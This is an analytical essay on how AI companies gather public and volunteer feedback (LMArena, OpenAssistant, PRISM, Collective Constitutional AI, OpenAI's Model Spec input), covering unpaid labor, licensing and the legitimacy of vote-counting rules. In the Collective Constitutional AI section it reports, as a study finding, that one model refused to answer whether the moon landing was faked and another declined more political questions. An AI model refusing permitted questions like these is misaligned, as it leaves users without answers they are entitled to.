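Long before chatbots, scholars argued that internet companies profit from unpaid work. *Free Labor* (Terranova, 2000) described such work as "simultaneously voluntarily given and unwaged, enjoyed and exploited". One of its examples was America Online, whose volunteers hosted chat rooms. In 1999, some of them asked the US Department of Labor to investigate whether the company owed them back wages. They had chosen to do the work and may have enjoyed it, but it also helped keep paying customers online.

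Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018) make an economic version of the argument in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* Companies usually treat data as a by-product of people using a service, which the company may keep and invest. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues argue that this ignores people's role in creating the data, gives them little incentive to supply good data and distributes the gains unequally. They propose treating data at least partly as labor, paid for through a market.

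Arena fits their description better than most websites do, because its votes are deliberate judgments of a kind that AI companies also buy, whereas a search engine learns from clicks that people make anyway. Angelopoulos told TechCrunch that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, which supply paid annotators. Arena's voters receive none of the money that developers spend there.

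In *User-Generated Content, Free Labour and the Cultural Industries*, Hesmondhalgh (2010) objects to treating all unpaid online activity as exploitation, since people have always done much worthwhile cultural work without pay. Arena's voters also differ from typical workers in some ways. They have no manager or quota, mostly ask questions whose answers they want for themselves, and can leave at any time without losing an income. The charge of exploitation is more convincing for people who vote hundreds of times than for someone who votes twice while writing a cover letter.

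If Arena had no costs and divided its annualized revenue of $100 million equally among its roughly ten million monthly visitors, each would get about $10 a year. Divided instead by all the votes cast on the site up to June 2026, the same revenue comes to about $1.20 per vote, or roughly $600 for 500 votes. The per-vote figure is not what a vote is worth, since it credits nothing to Arena's staff or computers, but it suggests that the most active voters contribute something of real value.

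Paying for votes could also make them less reliable. Arena's terms forbid paying or accepting compensation for a vote, which protects the ranking from companies that would buy support. If Arena itself paid per vote, it would attract people who click quickly for money and have to spend more on catching them. This is a good reason not to pay per vote, but it doesn't justify the company keeping all the proceeds. Arena could fund public research or release more data without rewarding anyone for a particular choice.

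### What users get in return

Arena gives users free access to models that would otherwise cost money, which may be worth far more than $10 a year to someone who can't afford several subscriptions. However, this access is not payment for voting, since people who never vote can chat with the same models as people who vote every day. Arena also reserves the right to start charging. In May 2025, it promised that the site would stay "open and accessible to everyone", but the terms that users accept don't include that promise.

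Free access also benefits Arena by attracting the people whose judgments it sells. Both sides can gain from this exchange, and most users probably think it's a good one, but they have little power to ask for better terms. The Next Web reports that Yupp, the only other startup to rank models by crowdsourced votes, closed in March 2026.

The public leaderboard benefits even people who have never visited the site. A small business can use it to choose a model, and a little-known developer can use it to show that its own is good. Latent Space, a podcast that interviewed Arena's chief executive, describes the leaderboard as a charity and notes that companies can't pay to get onto it or off it. There is no evidence that Arena has sold a place on it.

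The leaderboard isn't purely charitable, because its fame helps Arena sell evaluations. Arena also ranks its own customers' models, so the public has to trust it to keep the rankings separate from its sales. Anyone can look up a model's rank, but Arena charges for the detailed analysis that helps developers improve their models.

The appeal to released data is the weakest of the three replies. LMArena reported in January 2026 that its users had cast 50 million votes since the seed round, and that it had published 145,000 comparisons in the same period, or about 0.3%. The university project had promised to release 20%. The released comparisons are still useful to researchers, who would otherwise have very little data on how people judge current models.

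Releasing every conversation would expose many people, so privacy is a good reason to withhold them. Arena could publish far more of the bare results, such as which model won a comparison on a given day, without revealing anyone's prompts, so privacy is a weaker reason to withhold those. It would have to weigh publishing them against the risk of vote rigging. Neither privacy nor vote rigging fully explains why developers can receive conversations that the public can't see.

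### Companies that use volunteers' data

Open licenses also let companies profit from unpaid work. Under Apache 2.0, a company can train an assistant on OpenAssistant's conversations, sell access to it and keep the model secret. It doesn't have to pay the volunteers, tell them it used their work or publish its improvements. Some companies donated computing power to the project, but the license did not require it.

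Companies may also gain more from the same dataset than volunteers do. Anyone can download OASST2, and volunteers have the same legal rights to it as Google. But training a large model on it takes expensive computers, so a volunteer with an old laptop can do far less with it.

Even so, the charge of free labor is weaker here than against Arena. The volunteers agreed to give their work to everyone, including companies, and they still have the dataset they set out to build, since one company's use of it leaves no less for anyone else. A volunteer who objects to a company's product can help a competitor train on the same data. Arena's users can't download the full record of their community's votes, and its terms forbid them to collect data from the site automatically, so if they object, they can only stop voting.

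A project could choose a stricter license, but each kind has a drawback. A share-alike license requires people who publish an adapted dataset to offer it on the same terms. It might not apply to a company that trains a private model and publishes no data, because the law is unsettled on whether a trained model counts as an adaptation. A noncommercial license, like the one on PRISM's model answers, would exclude companies more directly, but it would also exclude a small startup that wanted to sell an assistant in a language the large companies neglect.

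## Whether open participation makes the norms legitimate

A license determines who may use volunteers' data, but not whether the volunteers' judgments should decide how an assistant treats everyone else. Suppose volunteers prefer answers about assisted dying that present both sides over answers that defend one. A model trained on their rankings will also present both sides to people who never took part. Those people can reasonably ask what right the volunteers had to set this norm for them.

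A norm is legitimate if the process that produced it gives the people subject to it reason to accept it. This is different from being a good norm. Someone whose party loses a fair election can think the new government's policies foolish and still accept its right to govern. Conversely, a company could write excellent rules for its assistant that nobody outside the company had authorized.

### The case for open participation

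Open projects look most legitimate when compared with company-run ones. Chalkidis found that developers' documents often leave it unclear who chose the goals of training. The developers seem to choose them on their company's behalf, and they rarely explain which goal should take priority when two conflict. OpenAssistant let anyone join, drew on thousands of people instead of a few dozen labelers, and published its guidelines, code and data. Kilcher and colleagues argue that this openness lets people filter the data in public view, which they expect to raise standards.

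There is also a philosophical argument for an open process. People who disagree about religion or politics are unlikely to agree on what an assistant should say, but they might agree on a fair way to decide. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) adopts the philosopher Iason Gabriel's view that designers should look for principles that people widely consider fair instead of trying to program in a single true morality. A process is fair if it gives nobody an arbitrary advantage, and people may accept the result of a fair process even if they would not have chosen it.

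Democratic theory offers four requirements for testing such a process: the people affected should be able to take part, they should have equal influence, they should be able to weigh one another's reasons, and their decision should determine the result. Theorists disagree about which matter most. Social choice theory mainly concerns fair ways to count preferences, and Huang and colleagues place RLHF's use of the Bradley–Terry model in this tradition. Deliberative theory puts more weight on discussion, as in citizens' juries.

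### Who takes part and how much each person counts

Letting anyone join doesn't ensure that the people affected take part. Ziems and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses a language model to help write clinical notes. The patients never use the model, but a mistake in the notes could harm them. Few patients would think to visit a website to rank a model's answers. OpenAssistant's volunteers were also mostly male and probably young, so they differed from many of the people who might use an assistant trained on their work.

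A random sample of the public includes people who wouldn't volunteer and gives everyone the same chance of an invitation, but hardly anyone gets one. Most future users of an assistant don't know that anyone is collecting comparisons, whereas voters generally know when an election is taking place and what it will decide. This weakens the defense of open projects that many people don't vote in elections either.

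People who do take part also have unequal influence if a project counts every comparison, because some submit more than others. A hobby project can reasonably give its hardest workers more say over a dataset they built. This is harder to justify once a company puts an assistant trained on that dataset into schools and hospitals, because pupils and patients never agreed to let enthusiasts decide for them.

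Giving everyone's judgment equal weight can also be unfair. Kirk and colleagues raise the possibility that people's social position affects their authority to define harm. Someone who uses a wheelchair, for example, can probably judge better than most people whether an answer about disability is patronizing, but would easily be outvoted. A project could give such judgments extra weight, but someone would then have to decide whose experience counts on which questions.

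### Choosing without discussing

Suppose a user tells an assistant that a neighbor has threatened him, and one possible answer is to call the police at once. Most voters may prefer that answer. Someone who has seen the police make such a dispute worse could give them a reason to hesitate, but she votes alone, so they never hear it, and the dataset records only that she disagreed.

Participants need to hear each other's reasons to have a discussion. Researchers can read the feedback that PRISM's participants wrote, an average of 29 words per conversation, but the participants judged the models without hearing from each other. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that a group that deliberates may reach different conclusions from people who answer one at a time.

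Galaxy Zoo kept judgments separate, which makes sense because the most confident speakers in a discussion can sway everyone else. Holding a debate before each of a million comparisons would also be impractical. Discussion is more useful for deciding the general rules that people apply when they compare answers, such as whether an assistant should ever take sides on abortion.

### Who wrote OpenAssistant's rules

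OpenAssistant's organizers issued such rules. Volunteers had to rank replies by how well they followed the rules, not by personal beliefs. An assistant asked for its opinion had to present at least two common viewpoints without adopting either. If the user insisted, it had to explain that by default it had no opinions. A volunteer who thought an assistant should openly condemn the death penalty was therefore supposed to rank a reply that condemned it below one that presented both views.

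Kilcher and colleagues report that the models they trained followed the guidelines very consistently. This consistency is good for quality, but it means many of the assistant's norms came from whoever wrote the guidelines rather than from the thousands of volunteers who applied them.

The organizers had a good defense of the instruction to put personal beliefs aside, because without it a group made up mostly of men could have trained its own opinions into the assistant. Volunteers could also read the rules before applying them, rate each one in a survey, and propose changes publicly on GitHub, which was more than most companies offered. But the guidelines included no promise of a vote on proposed changes, so volunteers who wanted a different rule had to persuade the people running the project.

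Arnstein (1969) described this difference between speaking and deciding in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*. Her ladder has eight rungs, each a way that American cities involved residents in planning. The lowest two (manipulation and therapy) give residents no real part. On the next three (informing, consultation and placation), officials may listen but keep the right to decide. Residents share power or hold it themselves only on the top three (partnership, delegated power and citizen control).

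By Arnstein's standard, OpenAssistant consulted its volunteers about the guidelines. Those who became moderators or developers arguably reached partnership, since they helped run the project. Unlike the residents Arnstein described, a dissatisfied group could also copy the openly licensed code and data and start again under its own rules, if it could afford the computing power.

Later writers make similar distinctions for AI. *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Labeling data counts as work, even when it is unpaid. Participation as justice means lasting partnerships that benefit the people involved. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) separates projects that use participants to improve a model's performance from those in which a community explores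 its own needs and goals.

Kirk and colleagues apply this criticism to their own project. They wanted PRISM to be participation as justice, in which people contribute knowledge of their own communities' needs. But they write that participation "remains thin" because the people whose feedback makes RLHF work don't usually share in the benefits or profits. They add that effective participation requires people to be heard as well as asked, which depends on developers and regulators. PRISM's participants could rate answers as they liked, but no developer had promised to act on the ratings.

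### How the counting rule picks the winner

Even if everyone affected had an equal vote, somebody would have to choose how to count the votes. Suppose 100 people rank three answers to a question about assisted dying. Answer A defends it, B sets out both sides, and C declines to discuss it. Fifty-one people rank them A, B, C, and the other 49 rank them B, C, A.

Ranked pairs, the method that OpenAssistant used to merge rankings, picks A because the same 51 people prefer it to both B and C. Under a Borda count, which gives each answer two points for every first place and one for every second place, B wins easily.

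Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers in the same order as a Borda count if the data is plentiful and covers every pair equally often. Fitting the model to this example, with A's score set at zero, gives the following results.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda points | 102 | 149 | 49 |
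| Bradley–Terry score | 0 | 0.71 | −0.80 |

The fitted model predicts that people choose B over A 67% of the time, although only 49% of this group do. B scores this high because all 100 people prefer it to C. Without C, both methods would have picked A. Whoever supplies the third answer, which in most projects is the developer, can therefore change the winner even if everyone's preferences stay the same.

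People who care about legitimacy could reasonably want either method, because choosing A respects the majority and choosing B avoids an answer that 49 people like least. But contributors who only compare answers don't get to choose the method, and many wouldn't know that a choice existed.

The counting rule also affects whether people benefit from answering honestly. If all 51 people who prefer A falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's total falls to 98 and C's rises to 100, so A wins with 102. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have this kind of incentive to misreport their preferences. Strangers who each see only a few pairs would find it difficult to change the result this way, but an organized group would find it easier.

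A Borda count also doesn't measure how much an answer matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps students apply to college in the US. Most of its users have well-off parents and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. If the information slightly annoys 80 students, a loss of one unit each, and helps the other 20 by 50 units each, the net benefit of including it is 920 units. But it loses the vote 80 to 20, so a reward model learns to give higher scores to answers that leave it out.

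Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, because a comparison doesn't record how strongly someone feels. They also caution that giving stronger feelings more weight could be dangerous, since a few fanatics might then outweigh everyone else.

Their alternative to an ordinary reward model estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. They tested it on HH-RLHF, in which some comparisons reward helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version, the answers themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained only on the helpfulness comparisons, and 77% when it was trained only on the harmlessness ones. On the combined data, the figure fell to 53%, which revealed the conflict without anyone labeling it. Developers can use this method to find where judgments conflict before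 they merge them, as Kirk and colleagues recommend, but it can't determine which judgments should prevail.

### When people want something harmful

Even a fair count of people's preferences may favor a bad norm. Kirk and colleagues point out that people can prefer things that conflict with their own interests, because they are short-sighted or lack information. For example, some participants want models that seem human, despite evidence that this can cause harm. A lonely user might enjoy an assistant that claims to love him and only later regret relying on it.

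Preferences can also conflict with other people's interests. Suppose nine out of ten voters enjoy jokes about a small ethnic group. Their votes would train an assistant to tell such jokes to everyone, including members of that group. Democracies usually limit majorities by protecting individual rights, and an assistant's developers could set similar limits. OpenAssistant did this partly by forbidding illegal content.

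Whoever decides which preferences are uninformed or harmful can dismiss any that they dislike. A developer who believes that users want too much flattery may be right, but could say the same about users who want fewer refusals. Limits on which preferences count are easier to accept if the developer publishes them in advance and explains them. Giving participants information and time to reconsider is often better than overruling them, but voting sites rarely do this.

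### Collective Constitutional AI

Some projects have asked the public for rules instead of ratings. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, people write a constitution, which is a list of principles such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". A model then uses these principles to compare pairs of answers, replacing many of the comparisons that annotators would otherwise make.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate written principles much more easily than crowdworkers' choices. People can say why they object to a phrase like "most respectful" in a principle, but a record of 100,000 clicks contains no wording for them to dispute.

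Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, let members of the public write such a constitution. Huang and colleagues describe the steps in the process.

1. The researchers recruit 1,002 American adults who match the population on age, gender, income and region. They exclude people who know nothing about generative AI, because such participants had given poor data in a pilot.
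2. Each participant votes "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, using a website called Polis. After 30 votes, they can add statements for others to vote on.
3. The researchers remove statements that are duplicates, nonsense, hateful or irrelevant, which leaves 275.
4. Software sorts the participants into groups that vote alike. It finds two, one of them nearly twice as large as the other.
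5. The researchers select the statements with the most support across both groups, merge similar ones, and reword them as principles.
6. They train one model on this Public constitution and another on the Standard constitution, which Anthropic's staff had put together, keeping everything else the same.

To measure support across groups, the researchers multiplied the shares of each group that agreed:

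consensus = P(agree in group 1) × P(agree in group 2)

If 98% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agree with a statement, its score is 0.49, although about 81% of all participants agree with it. The effective cutoff was 0.723, so a statement with 90% agreement in one group and 80% in the other would miss it with a score of 0.72.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process involves "a kind of rule by the majority". The objection is only partly fair, because the scoring prevents the larger group from imposing a rule that the smaller one rejects. But the scoring protects only the groups that the software finds, and people who make up 5% of a group hardly affect its share of agreement. A minority that needs a special protection can also fail to get it if most others disagree, because each group can block a statement but can't get one adopted alone.

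The process met the other requirements unevenly. The researchers invited people at random but screened out those who knew little about AI, which made the process less fair to people affected by it. They cite a finding that 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023, so the filter may have excluded many people. Participants could vote on each other's statements or add new ones in response, which is closer to a discussion than ranking answers alone but still far from a citizens' jury.

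The researchers also made many of the decisions. They wrote 21 statements to start the process, seven of them taken from ideas in Anthropic's constitution. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model could not do so. They set the cutoff so that both constitutions would contain 95 ideas, since a similar length made successful training more likely. Huang and colleagues disclosed these choices and published the votes, so others can check what a different cutoff would have produced.

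### What the public's constitution changed

The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities. It mostly described what an assistant should do, while Anthropic's focused more on what to avoid.

| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
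| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |

The public's model was about as capable and helpful as the Standard model, and it relied less on social stereotypes in all nine categories of a bias test. Raters' comparisons gave the Standard model a harmlessness score 22 Elo points higher, enough to win about 53% of comparisons. The difference was barely significant, and the paper's table labels the same scores "harmfulness", which would reverse their meaning.

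Some of the changes in behavior fit the new principles. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. But the public's model also declined more questions about political opinions. This made its answers to a set of survey questions two to three points less similar to those of every American political group, from very conservative to very liberal, even though its principles came from a public process.

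It is harder to tell how far the model followed any particular principle. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated it. The participants also didn't decide what should happen when principles conflict, so the model has to choose when, for example, the friendliest answer is not the most objective one.

Participants had real influence over the constitution but no say in whether Anthropic would use it. Anthropic later drew on the project to add one principle, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. On Arnstein's ladder this is consultation, because Anthropic decided which of the participants' ideas to adopt.

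### OpenAI's public input

The Model Spec is OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (OpenAI, February 2025) credits outside feedback for some of the changes to the Spec. At the time, OpenAI was also running pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed the models' behavior and suggested rules.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a larger effort, in which about 1,000 people living in 19 countries each saw five to 20 prompts and ranked four answers to each one. They explained their choices, scored OpenAI's criteria for judging the answers, and added criteria of their own. They could write their explanations in their native language but had to be able to read English.

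The participants did not review the Model Spec itself. A reasoning model applied it to the same answers, and OpenAI compared the model's rankings with the participants' rankings. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. The disagreements mostly concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

This figure is weaker evidence of public support than it appears. OpenAI chose the prompts and produced the answers, so participants couldn't object to a rule that none of the examples tested. The model that applied the Spec had also been trained on earlier human preference data. OpenAI acknowledges that this probably influenced how the model interpreted the rules, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than the Spec.

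OpenAI then turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. In one, a reasoning model suggested changes to the Spec and tested whether they would bring its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether the participants' explanations supported them. For instance, the researcher noticed that participants would want an assistant to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But no researcher could read the responses of a much larger group this closely.

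OpenAI's internal reviewers made the final decisions, adopting some proposals, postponing others and rejecting the rest for reasons of principle or practicality. Nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. OpenAI warns that a process with so many automated parts may not be legitimate enough, because people may find those parts hard to interpret.

As of March 2026, outsiders could influence OpenAI's Model Spec, but only the company had the formal power to change it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose a change and that a group drawn from different departments approves the final version. It adds that many changes have come from public feedback, including feedback forms and deliberate efforts to gather democratic input.

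### What participants could decide

| Process | What participants decided | What others decided |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | How replies ranked under the guidelines | The guidelines, and which suggested changes to accept |
| PRISM | How highly to rate each answer, by any standard | How to combine the ratings, and whether to train on them |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Which statements to propose and support | Which statements to remove, where to set the cutoff, and whether to use the constitution |
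| OpenAI's 2025 study | How to rank answers, and what reasons and criteria to give | Which questions to ask, which changes to propose, and whether to adopt them |

None of these processes lets participants overrule the organizers. Defenders can reply that a company shouldn't let 1,000 people who have seen only a few examples set its rules. OpenAI's reviewers considered risks that didn't appear in the data, such as someone using a permissive rule to manipulate voters on a huge scale. OpenAI also points out that participants judged erotic content, for example, without having to weigh it against children's safety. If the participants got this wrong, the company would have to answer for the harm.

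This is a good argument for letting a company block a dangerous rule, but a weaker one for letting it decide everything else. A company could commit in advance to adopt any proposal that passes a public vote unless it publishes a specific safety reason for refusing. It could also take the final wording back to participants, which OpenAI didn't do. Both would take time and money, but neither would require the company to give up control over safety.

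Another defense is that assistants don't need a single set of norms. Users can already ask for a blunter tone or a different point of view without first persuading a majority. PRISM found that no model was most people's favorite, which supports giving users this choice. OpenAI's Model Spec treats many of its rules as defaults that users can override, and describes its fixed rules as relatively few.

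Fixed rules need legitimacy most, because a user who dislikes a default can change it, but one who objects to a fixed rule can only complain or use another assistant. OpenAI reports that it is less likely to adopt the public's suggestions the higher a rule's authority, so participants have the least influence over the rules that users can't change. OpenAI has a sensible reason for caution, since many of its fixed rules guard against serious harm.
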